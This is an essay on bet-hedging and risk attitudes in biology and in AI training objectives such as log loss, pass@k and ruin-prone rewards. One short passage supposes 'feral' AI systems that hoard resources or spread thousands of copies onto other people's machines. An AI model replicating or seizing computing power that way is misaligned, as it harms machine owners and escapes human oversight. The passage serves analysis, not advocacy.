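Biologists and philosophers have had trouble saying what selection acts on even for ordinary organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates four questions that people often confuse. For AI, it helps to ask what gets copied, what succeeds or fails in the world, and what has the trait in question.

If we treat a model's weights as its genotype, its running instances inherit them exactly and differ only in their instructions, stored notes and the randomness in their output. They share flaws more fully than cloned plants do, so a security hole or a new law can affect all of them at once, as a drought can affect every plant of one genotype. But selection among instances doesn't change the weights, so the next copy is the same whichever instances succeed or fail.

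Each AI model inherits from its predecessor, with changes. Developers pass on designs, training methods and data, and some of the data may be text that an earlier model wrote. Pope regards training on such text as the riskier of the two routes to rapid progress discussed in the essay, because feedback from model to model could carry AI systems away from human values. If a habit shows up in the text developers keep, the next model could learn it even though nobody chose it.

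A hypothetical model family shows how hedging could arise at this level. Its instances can work in a bold style, acting without asking, or in a careful style that asks for confirmation. Four years in five are ordinary, and in the fifth a scandal turns customers against bold systems. Each figure is the factor by which use of the family grows in a year:

| Family | Ordinary year | Scandal year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
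|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bold | 2 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.10 |
| All careful | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Half of each, at random | 1.55 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.36 |

The mixed family meets the strict definition of bet-hedging because it grows fastest in the long run, even though its average is lower than the bold family's. Each instance works in the style it happened to receive and holds nothing in reserve, so an engineer who examined only one would find no sign of bet-hedging.

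The example depends on conditions that may rarely hold. This year's use must determine next year's, scandals must affect the whole model family, and each new model must inherit the mixture. There must also be enough rounds for the difference in growth to have a visible effect, and a company that releases a few models a year goes through far fewer rounds than natural selection in a desert. Developers can also anticipate a scandal, or respond to one by changing the model. If a company offers both styles to spread its risk, there is a motive to hedge, but it belongs to the company rather than the models.

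Developers' choices could favour individual caution more directly. If customers prefer agents that back up their work, every instance of the successful family will make backups. Those backups are a form of insurance, but customers would soon object to an agent that hoarded their storage space.

Feral systems would have no customers to object. An instance that had to find its own computing power might survive longer with a reserve, so selection could favour instances that built one up. But selection could equally favour a program that spread thousands of copies over other people's machines, each with no reserve. Such a lineage would survive the loss of most of its members, as a desert plant's lineage does, and its copies would take computing power from the machines' owners whether or not any copy wanted it.

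## Whether individuals inherit their lineage's attitude to risk

The individuals in a lineage that hedges well might be indifferent to risk. But selection might instead have given them a dislike of risk that matches the lineage's needs, in which case bet-hedging would be evidence about their motives. Economists and biologists have worked out what form this inherited dislike would have to take. It is stranger than ordinary caution, and it isn't clear that any animal has it.

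### Two lotteries over offspring

*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) uses an example from the economist Arthur Robson (1996) to show how an individual's interests can differ from its genotype's. Individuals choose between two lotteries whose prizes are offspring. In lottery A, a single coin toss decides the outcome for everyone who chose it, so they all leave 9 offspring or all leave 1. In lottery B, each individual has its own coin toss and leaves either 8.5 offspring or 1.

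An individual that cares only about its own number of offspring should prefer A, because A's bad outcome is the same as B's, its good outcome is better, and its average is 5 instead of 4.75. But in a large population the separate tosses of B average out, so the B-choosers multiply by 4.75 in every generation. The A-choosers multiply by 9 in half the generations and by 1 in the rest, which gives a geometric mean of √9 = 3. After ten typical generations, the B-choosers have grown about a hundred times as much as the A-choosers.

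Robson inferred that selection can favour preferences that treat shared and private risks differently. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, describe this as greater aversion to aggregate risk than to idiosyncratic risk. This preference is the closest an individual comes to having its lineage's attitude to risk. To pick B, an individual would have to dislike sharing its luck with everyone else. Ordinary caution would not be enough, since B protects nobody from the bad outcome. Such an individual would also give up more to protect itself from a drought than from an equally likely and equally deadly accident of its own, and it might store food as part of that protection. If animals have this preference, it gives some support to the inference from evolution to reserves, but only for reserves against shared disasters.

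The mathematics does not show that individuals inherit their lineage's attitude to risk. Robson and Samuelson describe two ways selection could produce the favoured choices. Individuals might have utility functions, which assign a value to each outcome, and choose whatever gives them the highest expected value. Or selection might hard-wire the choices, and the utility function would then be only an analyst's way of describing them. Both lead to the same growth rate, so the theory cannot establish whether the choices are motivated or hard-wired.

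An animal's caution is also poor evidence for this preference. Okasha considers an animal that takes 5 units of food for certain over an even chance of 1 or 9. Selection might favour that choice because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, or because variation in offspring number slows the genotype's growth even if every unit adds the same number of offspring. Only the second explanation involves bet-hedging, while the first is insurance. Okasha compares this with the economist Maurice Allais's view that people may refuse a gamble either because extra money is worth less to them or because they dislike risk itself.

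*Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* reports that foraging experiments have largely supported predictions based on how food affects fitness, though some results are inconsistent. The supporting cases include plants. If a plant can respond to variation in its food supply as the theory predicts, the same response in an animal cannot alone show that the animal has a motive to avoid risk.

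Whether selection penalises shared risk depends on which riskless alternative one compares it with. Robson and Samuelson discuss a result by Robatto and Szentes, who model populations that grow continuously. In lottery A the population multiplies by 9 or by 1, and the average of those factors is 5. A population that multiplied by 5 every generation would grow much faster than the A-choosers, so the shared risk looks harmful. But one can also describe the same lottery by its growth rates, which are the logarithms of the factors, about 2.2 and 0. Their average is 1.1, and a population growing steadily at that rate triples each generation, exactly as the A-choosers do in the long run, so the shared risk is harmless by this comparison.

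Robson and Samuelson find that the distinction between shared and private risk matters again, even for rates, once individuals take time to mature. Rare shared shocks to fertility speed up a population's growth if they affect the young and slow it down if they affect the old. On their account, selection should favour people who seek shared risks to their income when young and avoid them when older, which would fit with people leaving the stock market late in life. Such an inherited attitude would make some individuals bolder, so it could not support a general claim that unpredictability makes individuals cautious.

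### Offspring as a share of the population

Robson's individual seems irrational because it turns down a better lottery. Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), argues that the puzzle comes from counting offspring in the wrong way. One offspring in a population of ten is a tenth of the next generation, while a thousand offspring in a population of a million are a thousandth of it. The single offspring will usually have many more descendants in the long run. Grafen therefore uses relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average in the same conditions. He concludes that selection leads to individuals that act as if they were maximising their expected relative fitness.

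This changes the conclusion about the 60/40 example. In a population where 60% choose a and 40% choose b, the average is 1.8 offspring in good generations and 1.2 in bad ones. The table shows each individual's number of offspring as a multiple of the average for that generation.

| | Good generation (60%) | Bad generation (40%) | Expected relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a | 3/1.8 = 1.67 | 0 | 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 |
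| Chooses b | 0 | 3/1.2 = 2.5 | 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 |

Neither type is worse off, because those that choose b expect fewer offspring but have them when everyone else has few. The same is true of Cooper's rabbits. The mixed population multiplies by 2.5 in a snowy winter and by 1.25 in a snowless one, so a dark rabbit's expected relative fitness is ½ × 1/2.5 + ½ × 2/1.25 = 1, the same as a white rabbit's. Grafen rejects the idea of "coin-flipping altruism" for this reason.

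If relative fitness is the right measure, the dark rabbits are no longer losers, so they no longer support the objection to reading motives into bet-hedging. But relative fitness supports that objection in another way. When 60% of the population chooses a and 40% chooses b, an individual that wanted as large a share of the next generation as possible would have no reason to prefer a, b or randomising between them, since all three give it an expected relative fitness of 1. If only half of the population chose a, that choice would be worth 0.6 × 3/1.5 = 1.2 and b would be worth 0.8, so such individuals would move towards a until the proportions reached 60/40. They would do this because too few others were choosing a, and none of them would be trying to spread its own risk.

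Grafen also argues that the variance of one individual's output does not affect selection. The proof uses an imaginary species in which each generation is equally likely to face wet or dry conditions. Each mother divides her effort between offspring that survive only in wet conditions and those that survive only in dry ones. If every mother with the same genotype must divide her effort the same way, selection favours an equal split.

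Grafen then lets each mother gamble by tossing her own coin to decide which kind of offspring gets a share ½ + t of her effort and which gets ½ − t. A mother with t = 0 always splits her effort equally, and half of it succeeds whatever the weather. A mother with t = ½ puts all her effort into one kind, so all of it succeeds or none does. Half succeeds on average in both cases, but the variance of a mother's success is t², which rises from 0 in the first case to ¼ in the second.

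In a very large population, about half of the gamblers bet on wet conditions and half on dry ones. About half of the gamblers' total effort therefore succeeds every year, as does half of the careful mothers' effort, so neither genotype displaces the other. Selection in this setting does not penalise variance in each mother's success, so it could not have made mothers cautious.

The proof assumes that each mother tosses her own coin. If all the gamblers based their bets on the same event, such as whether it rained on 1 May, and that event didn't predict the rest of the year, they would all make the same bet and the careful mothers would win. Cautious types can also evolve under Grafen's result. If few individuals leave offspring in some kind of year, a mutant that does well in that kind of year can make large proportional gains. Stable strategies therefore tend to cover all conditions reasonably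 well, which can look like an aversion to variance. But this pattern results from competition between genotypes and isn't evidence of what the mothers are trying to achieve.

### Could an animal want relative success?

The biologist John McNamara showed in 1995 that one can describe the same behaviour as a distortion of probabilities. The favoured strategy maximises ordinary expected offspring if one replaces the true probability p(s) of each condition s with

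p*(s) ∝ p(s) / (average fitness of the population in s)

In the 60/40 example, the weights are 0.6/1.8 for good generations and 0.4/1.2 for bad ones. Both equal one third, so each condition has a probability of ½ after rescaling. An individual with the favoured genotype therefore behaves as if good and bad generations were equally likely. Under those odds, a and b would each average 1.5 offspring. The individual looks like a pessimist to an observer who knows the real odds. But the distorted probabilities describe its behaviour and need not be its beliefs, since it may not know the odds at all.

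Okasha uses this result to explain a disagreement between Robson and another economist, Philip Curry. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent picks the option with the highest expected value on some scale of its own. If all risk is private, an individual that values each additional offspring equally will make the choices that selection favours. If all risk is shared, an individual that values the logarithm of its offspring number will do so. Zhang and colleagues point out that investors, too, should maximise the geometric mean only if their utility is logarithmic. Robson showed that when risk is partly shared and partly private, no scale based on an individual's own offspring number will always lead to the choices that selection favours. An individual facing an even chance of 9 or 1 offspring cannot tell from the odds whether the risk is shared or private,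 although the two affect its genotype differently.

Curry showed in 2001 that expected utility theory works again if the individual values its offspring number relative to the population average. In Robson's lotteries, the better choice then depends on what the rest of the population chooses. If nearly everyone chooses B, the average is always 4.75, and a rare individual should choose A because it can expect ½ × (9 + 1)/4.75, or about 1.05 times the average. If nearly everyone chooses A, a rare individual should choose B because it can expect ½ × (4.75/9 + 4.75/1), or about 2.6 times the average. The two choices are equally good when about 7.5% of the population choose A. A genotype that mixes the lotteries in this proportion grows slightly faster than one whose bearers all choose B, multiplying by 4.76 per generation rather than 4.75.

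Selection therefore favours B outright only if genotypes cannot produce mixtures. Grafen assumes that they can, and calls this assumption untrue but often reasonable. In either case, a desire for relative success would not be a fixed attitude to risk, because the same individual should take the shared gamble only when few others do.

Okasha doubts that selection could make individuals desire relative reproductive success. An individual's relative success depends on how many offspring everyone else has. Tracking that number is hard, and probably impossible for most organisms. Selection may have been able to produce only creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex. Okasha contrasts this with care for relatives. Two siblings who each cared only about themselves would betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other but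 both do better if they cooperate. Selection can favour cooperation between relatives, and it seems to have done so by making people care about their kin. What benefits a lineage can therefore become an individual's motive, but an animal can usually find its relatives more easily than it can estimate the average success of its species.

Animals may not need to calculate averages or sense their relative success to inherit their lineage's attitude to risk. Droughts and hard winters usually affect everyone, so selection could favour a particular dread of drought or a habit of storing food before winter. But insurance would often favour the same dread and habit, so neither would in itself be evidence of an attitude inherited from the lineage.

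The experimental evidence on animals is suggestive at most. Okasha cites studies in which rats violated expected utility theory in much the same way as people do. They broke the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one prize to another also prefers a chance of winning the first to an equal chance of winning the second, if losing has the same result in both cases. If selection works on relative success while animals care about absolute success, one would expect some violations of this kind. Okasha leaves open whether evolution explains the specific violations that researchers have found.

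### Helping relatives through bad years

Since animals do care for their kin, a lineage might hedge by way of that care. Kennedy, Higginson and colleagues (2018), in *Altruism in a volatile world*, propose that an animal may give up some offspring of its own to make its relatives' success steadier, which they call altruistic bet-hedging. They start from Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping a relative if rb > c. Here c is what the helper loses, b is what the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. Kennedy and colleagues extend it to

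r(bμ + v·bσ) > cμ + v·cσ

The terms bμ and cμ are the average gain and loss. The term bσ measures how much the help steadies the relative's success, cσ measures how much helping makes the helper's own success less steady, and v measures how much the population's average success varies between years.

In one of their simulated populations, individuals without help leave 4 offspring in good years and 1 in bad years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. A helper gives up 0.5 offspring every year. The relative it helps has 1.5 more offspring in bad years but 0.2 fewer in good years, an average gain of 0.65. Multiplied by their relatedness (r = ½), that gain is about 0.33, which is less than the 0.5 the helper loses. If only average offspring number mattered, selection should eliminate helping.

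But an extra offspring counts for more in a bad year, when the rest of the population has few. If we divide each year's change by that year's population average while helpers are rare, the relative gains ½ × (1.5/1 − 0.2/4) = 0.725 and the helper loses ½ × (0.5/1 + 0.5/4) = 0.31. Half of the relative's gain is 0.36, which is more than the helper's loss, so selection favours helping. The advantage shrinks as helpers spread, because they make the population's average steadier and so reduce v. The population may therefore end up with a mixture of helpers and non-helpers.

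The effect also depends on what helpers can know. In the simulations, when helpers could identify bad years reliably and with little loss of fitness, those that helped only in bad years displaced those that hedged by always helping.

dos Santos, Downing and colleagues (2024), in *Altruism and natural selection in a variable environment*, dispute the idea that steadiness is what selection favours. The formula of Kennedy and colleagues is an approximation, and an exact version shows that help can spread even though it makes relatives' success more variable. In their example, individuals again have 4 offspring in good years and 1 in bad years, and helping costs 0.25. The help takes 3.5 offspring from the relative in a good year and adds 3.5 in a bad one, so it brings no average gain and raises the variance of a helped helper's success from 2.25 to 4. Selection still favours it while it is rare.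 The 3.5 offspring lost in a good year are less than one average family, whereas the 3.5 gained in a bad year are more than three. The timing of the help matters, and making the relative's success steadier is neither necessary nor enough.

They then examined 17 populations of 15 bird species in which helpers, usually grown offspring, assist breeding pairs. Helpers did not consistently reduce the variance of the breeders' success, and on average variance rose slightly, though not significantly. The average benefit of help was 0.58 (95% credible interval 0.20 to 0.83), and the benefit from its effects in variable conditions was −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.10). The second effect was negligible in 14 populations and counted against helping in the other three, including the Galapagos mockingbird, which Kennedy and colleagues had used to illustrate how variability could favour help.

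Supporters of altruistic bet-hedging can point to the white-browed sparrow weaver, an African bird. Lab Manager reported that Andrew Young of the University of Exeter described a study of the species as the strongest evidence yet for the idea. In the comparison by dos Santos and colleagues, the species had the largest positive effect from variability, at 0.13, but its average benefit from help was 0.86, so the average gain explains most of the advantage even in this favourable case. Dos Santos and colleagues call their analysis preliminary because several populations had only three or four seasons of data and they could not measure what helpers gave up.

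If altruistic bet-hedging occurs, it would show that an individual's motive can help its lineage hedge against risk. But the motive would be an urge to feed a relative's chicks, and the helper would not need any view about variance. The urge would also lead the helper to give food away, which is not what someone worried about hoarding would predict.

### Small populations

Grafen's claim that an individual's own variance does not matter assumes a very large population. An approximate formula from John Gillespie, which Okasha explains, shows how the claim fails in small ones. If risk is private, a type's fitness is roughly its mean offspring number minus the variance divided by the population size N. Suppose a successful bet in the wet-and-dry example leaves a mother two offspring and a failed one leaves none. Her mean and variance are then both 1, so gambling reduces her fitness by 1/N. The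 reduction is 0.1 in a population of ten and 0.0001 in a population of ten thousand. In a tiny, isolated group, selection could therefore favour individuals that avoid risk, even without shared risks.

This exception is consistent with the idea of relative fitness. In a small population, a mother with many offspring noticeably raises the average to which we compare her own success, so her good years count for less. Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen (2017), in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, extend Grafen's account to finite populations and find that selection still acts only through the arithmetic average of a suitable measure of relative fitness. But their result covers only the expected change over a single step, and they have not connected it to the strategies that win in the long run.

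The classical rule is that a hedger evolves if and only if its geometric mean fitness is higher than its rival's. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024) argue in *Beyond the (geometric) mean* that chance events in real populations undermine this rule. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* reports their finding that, when the geometric means differ by about 0.01, the strategy that the rule predicts will win can become the less likely winner in a population of around 100.

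The same paper simulates populations of 100, using figures close to those in the rainfall example as growth factors. A specialist multiplies by 0.6 or 1 with equal chances, while a diversified hedger multiplies by 0.8 or 0.79. All the populations eventually die out. The hedger has the higher geometric mean and is more likely to have survived for about the first thirty generations. After about forty, the specialist is more likely to have survived, though by a very small margin in a million runs. The hedger shrinks by about a fifth every generation, whereas a lucky specialist can go several generations without shrinking. The safer strategy therefore depends on the time horizon, and there may be no single attitude to risk that members could inherit and that would suit their lineage at every horizon.

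Population size can also change which strategy evolves. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates organisms of a fast type and a slow type, which resemble ordinary bacteria and persisters. Parents pass on a probability of producing each type, and this probability can mutate. With room for 100 organisms, the population grows fastest if about 80% of newborns are fast, but it lasts longest if almost none are.

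The simulated populations evolved strategies between these two. Larger populations came close to the fastest-growing mixture, and smaller ones evolved safer mixtures. The averages combine many runs, each restarted after an extinction, so strategies that kept a population alive longer carried more weight. The result therefore partly reflects which populations lasted, not only which individuals out-reproduced their neighbours. Each organism keeps the type it was born with, so none has a decision to make, even in the smallest populations.

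## What gradient training rewards, and over which unit

An AI model's attitude to risk has to come from training or from selection among finished models, because it cannot inherit one, as an animal might, from ancestors that lived through droughts. In training, the objective plays the role that long-run growth plays for a genotype, and the attitude to risk that results depends on whether the objective scores a single attempt, a set of attempts or a long series of decisions.

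The 60/40 environment makes the differences easy to calculate. Suppose each training task has hidden conditions that are good in 60% of tasks and bad in the rest. The model chooses action a with probability q and action b otherwise. An attempt succeeds and scores 1 if the model chooses a in good conditions or b in bad ones, and scores 0 otherwise.

| What training scores | Best share of a | What hedges |
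|---|---|---|
| The reward of each attempt | 100% | Nothing |
| The probability the model gave to what happened (log loss) | 60% | The model's probabilities |
| Whether either of two attempts succeeds | 60% | The pair |
| Whether any of three attempts succeeds | 55% | The set of three |
| A long episode that ruin can cut short | Depends on how rewards build up | Sometimes the individual policy |

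### Rewarding each attempt

The average reward of an attempt is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This keeps rising as q rises, so the best policy is always to choose a.

Hedging benefits a genotype because bad conditions strike all its bearers together, but shared conditions don't make gradient training reward hedging in the same way. Suppose that all the attempts in a batch face the same conditions. A good batch pushes q up, and a bad one pushes it down about as far. These effects add up, so if six of ten typical batches push towards a and four towards b, the model ends up two pushes closer to a. Growth multiplies across generations, and a single zero makes the whole product zero, so a genotype whose bearers all chose a would have died out in the first of the four bad generations.

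This tendency towards one answer also appears in practice. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning converges to policies with almost no randomness. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the expected-return objective itself.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, using a measure of difference called KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the 60/40 environment, a earns 0.6 on average and b earns 0.4. A model that starts at 60% a ends up as follows:

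| Strength of penalty (β) | Share of a after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

The remaining variety comes from the starting model and is not a hedge. A model that initially chose a 10% of the time would reach only 12% with β at 1, although a is the better action. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that the variety of a model's answers keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy in training.

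### Predicting what comes next

Before reinforcement learning, developers pretrain a language model to predict text. Suppose that in a collection of weather reports, the words "tomorrow will be" precede "dry" 60% of the time and "wet" 40% of the time. If the model gives "dry" a probability of q, its average log loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The same equation determined the best mixture for the genotype. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 0.98 at q = 0.9. It is infinite at q = 1, because the model then assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs.

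The two problems match because both involve multiplication. The probability a model assigns to a text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each word in turn. For six dry reports and four wet ones, a model with q = 0.6 assigns the sequence a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. A model with q = 0.9 assigns it a probability about 22 times smaller, and a model with q = 1 assigns it zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gradient training can average over many examples.

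It is also the mathematics of Kelly betting. Imagine a gambler who divides an entire bankroll between a and b in every round, and gets back three times whatever was on the winning action. Tal and Tran write the long-run growth rate of such a bankroll in a form that here becomes

log 3 − H(p) − D(p‖q)

H(p) is the unavoidable uncertainty of the conditions, about 0.67. D(p‖q) measures how far the bets depart from the true odds, and is zero when q = 0.6. It is also the amount by which the model's log loss exceeds its minimum. So a predictor that cuts its log loss by 0.1 would, if it bet on its predictions, raise its growth rate by 0.1 per round. The payout appears only in the first term, so it doesn't affect the best bets. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proves a related result, that the best strategy for gamblers who prepare for the worst case is the one that is best under log loss, whatever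 the payouts.

A Kelly gambler has money and wants more of it, but pretraining involves no money and no bets. The model does not even choose a word during pretraining; the training program only reads the probability it gave to the word that came next. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, set out the parallels between gambling and bet-hedging in cells, and note that biology has "no equivalent to a gambler or investor", because each cell processes information separately. A language model differs from a dormant seed in that a single network holds the probabilities of both outcomes. This does not mean that it prefers one of them, just as someone can forecast a 40% chance of rain without minding whether it rains.

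Even the gambler in this example keeps no reserve, since the whole bankroll is at stake in every round. Real gamblers often hold money back. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' decisions over long periods of betting, describes how the professional gambler Bill Benter staked less than Kelly's formula recommends, so that errors in estimating the odds would do less damage. His reason for keeping a reserve came from doubts about his estimates, not from the formula.

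Pretraining may still teach a model to write or act like someone who wants reserves, because people who save and insure themselves wrote much of the text. A model could learn this equally well from text about an entirely predictable world.

### Rewarding a set of attempts

When a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, one right answer among several attempts may be all that a developer needs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If all k attempts face the same hidden conditions, it equals

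0.6(1 − (1 − q)^k) + 0.4(1 − q^k)

For k = 2, this is greatest when 0.6(1 − q) = 0.4q, which gives q = 0.6. For k = 3, the condition is 0.6(1 − q)² = 0.4q², which gives q ≈ 0.55.

| Attempts in the set | Best share of a | Chance of a success | Chance if all choose a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 60% |
| 3 | 55% | 88% | 60% |
| 8 | 51% | 99.6% | 60% |

With two possible conditions, attempts scored in pairs are split between the conditions in exact proportion to their odds, as the winning genotype's offspring are. In larger sets, the split is more even than the genotype's would be, because a second success adds nothing to a set's score, while every surviving plant adds seeds to its lineage.

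The distinction between aggregate and idiosyncratic risk applies here too. If each attempt faced separate conditions, two attempts that both chose *a* would have an 84% chance of at least one success, and no mixture would do better. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case with odds of 75 to 25. A policy should always pick the likelier option if it has one try, but should mix if it has two or more. Once the rewards are fixed and known, it should always pick the better option, however many tries it has.

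To train on pass@k, a program has to divide the credit for a set's success among its members. The basic method in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives every member of a set the highest reward that any member earned. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) averages over all the sets that could be formed from a batch. Suppose a model makes four attempts, one of them right, and k is 2. The right answer then gets a weight of 1/2 and each wrong one gets 1/6. A wrong answer gets a third as much because a partner drawn from the other three attempts has a one-in-three chance of being right. It earns credit for another attempt's success, much as the genes for dark coats survive a snowy winter in white rabbits. The model makes each attempt without access to the others.

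Walder and Karkhanis trained language models this way and measured the percentage of problems the models solved on math and coding tests. The table compares training on single attempts with training on sets of eight.

| Model and test | One attempt, trained on singles | One attempt, trained on sets | 16 attempts, trained on singles | 16 attempts, trained on sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
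| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

In all four comparisons, training on sets made the average attempt slightly worse but the set better. This is very close to the strict definition of bet-hedging, with the set in place of the lineage.

Training on sets does not always make single attempts worse. On ARC-AGI-1, a harder test of reasoning, training on single attempts stalled and left Gemma solving only 2% of puzzles at the first attempt. Training on sets of eight raised this to 27%, probably because the varied attempts helped the model find solutions it could then learn from. Walder and Karkhanis also tried switching from sets of eight to single attempts after 1,500 steps, which improved the results for sets without making single attempts worse. Chen and colleagues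 found no loss on single attempts either. Variety that does not lower the average is a good way to explore, but it is not bet-hedging in the strict sense.

Training on sets can also make individual attempts riskier. In a small example by Walder and Karkhanis, a policy aims at a number and misses by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the square of the number it hits, up to 1, and zero above 1. If training scores each attempt separately, the ideal aim is about 0.86, which leaves a safety margin like the ones Haaland and colleagues calculated for animals. If only the best of eight attempts counts, the others can fail without lowering the reward, so the ideal aim rises to about 0.97, even though more than a third of attempts then overshoot and get no reward.

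### From single attempts to log loss

The three objectives so far belong to one family. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks on which an attempt is either right or wrong. If p is the chance of getting a task right, then

slope of log p = slope of pass@1 + ½ × slope of pass@2 + ⅓ × slope of pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, so in the 60/40 environment the best share of *a* is 100%. Keeping two terms lowers it to 80%, keeping three lowers it to about 68%, and keeping all of them lowers it to 60%.

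The paper's method needs only a small change to an ordinary training program: dividing each attempt's reward by the average reward of all attempts at the same task. Grafen's relative fitness uses the same kind of calculation. If a model nearly always chooses a, its rare successes in bad conditions get a large weight, just as offspring born in a bad year count for more. As the program makes more attempts at each task, it includes more terms of the series, and the best policy comes closer to the genotype's.

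GRPO, a popular training method for language models, uses a different divisor: it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a policy chooses a 90% of the time, nine attempts in ten succeed in good conditions and one in ten in bad conditions, but the standard deviation is 0.3 in both. The division therefore doesn't change the balance between good and bad tasks, and the best policy is still to always choose a. So the choice of divisor, which developers would normally make for other reasons, can determine whether a model learns the hedging mixture.

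### Several tries within one episode

*Learning to Correct* (2026) trains models on several attempts made one after another. A checker assesses each attempt, and the model can use its earlier attempts and their results when it tries again. The whole episode earns a reward of 1 if the model succeeds within the allowed number of attempts. In the 60/40 environment, a model with two attempts can choose a and, if that fails, choose b, so it always succeeds. A model that makes its two attempts independently succeeds at most 76% of the time.

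The hedge now takes place within a single episode. The second try has option value in the economist's sense, because the model uses it after learning the result of the first. If the model could spend tries on other things, training would reward it for saving one until it knew that result. Unlike pass@k with separate attempts, this objective can therefore teach a policy to keep something in reserve for its own later use, although here it would never need more than one spare try.

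### When ruin ends all later reward

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, imagine a robot that gets 100 points for every delivery, minus 1 point for each time step it takes. The direct route, through a crowd, needs 10 steps, and on average one trip in a hundred ends with someone destroying the robot. The safe route needs 20. If training scores each trip separately, the direct route is better, at about 89 points against 80. If it adds up the rewards of a whole working life, the totals are these:

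| Trips planned | Always direct | Always safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 |

From 23 trips onwards, the safe route has the higher expected total. The objective is still an arithmetic mean with no penalty for risk, but a robot that is destroyed loses everything it would have earned later. If training fixed the number of time steps instead of trips, the safe route would take longer to overtake the direct one, about 1,900 steps, because a robot on the direct route delivers twice as often.

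The best policy over 100 trips is to take the safe route until eleven trips are left and then cut through the crowd, because by then the robot has little future reward to lose. Discounting later rewards also favors cutting through the crowd. Over a very long working life, the safe route is better only if each trip counts for at least about 92% as much as the one before.

This is insurance rather than bet-hedging, because caution raises the robot's own expected reward. The objective can also favour keeping a reserve. Suppose the robot could carry spare parts that reduced its reward by 5 points a trip but saved it from destruction in the crowd. It would do best to take the direct route and carry the parts on every trip except the last five. A second set would be useless if the first always worked, so the objective favours a reserve of a definite size, just as small birds in winter do best with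 a reserve of a definite size.

The 60/40 environment shows that the risk of ruin is not always enough to produce caution. An agent starts with 1 unit of resources and divides its stock between a and b in each of ten rounds. Whatever it put on the right action triples, and it loses the rest.

| Share of stock on a | Expected final stock | Expected rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 357 | 1.5 |
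| 60% | 85 | 10 |

If training rewards the final stock, the best policy puts everything on a, even though this nearly always ends in ruin, as it did for the genotype that always chose a. If training gives one point for each round the agent survives, the best policy puts something on both actions, but the exact split makes no difference. Maximising expected reward therefore leads to caution when ruin would end a steady stream of reward, but it can favour risking ruin when reward can multiply without limit, because a few enormous successes can outweigh many ruins.

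### Rewards that compound

A process is non-ergodic if the average over many separate runs differs from the average over one long run. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent starts with 100 points and chooses how much of its wealth to stake on each toss of a fair coin. It wins 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% of the stake, so the agent maximizes its expected return by always staking everything. If it does, after two tosses it has 225, 90, 90 or 36 points with equal chances. The average is about 110, but three of the four outcomes leave it with less than it started with, and in the long run it almost certainly loses nearly everything.

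The agent's wealth grows fastest in the long run if it stakes a quarter of that wealth on each toss and keeps the rest in reserve. One win and one loss then multiply its wealth by 1.125 × 0.9, or about 1.01, compared with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 if it stakes everything. Staking a quarter gives a lower arithmetic mean and a lower variance than staking everything, which is the same trade-off as a genotype's bet-hedging, but within the life of a single agent.

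Standard training does not reliably find such a policy. According to Baumann and colleagues, agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did better than if they had staked everything but still ended with less than they started with. The paper reviews three remedies:

- Training can reward changes in a transformed version of the agent's wealth. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) learns a suitable transformation from data, so that maximising the expected changes also maximises long-run growth. For wealth that multiplies, taking the logarithm has this effect.
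- Training can add an estimate of the geometric mean to the usual objective.
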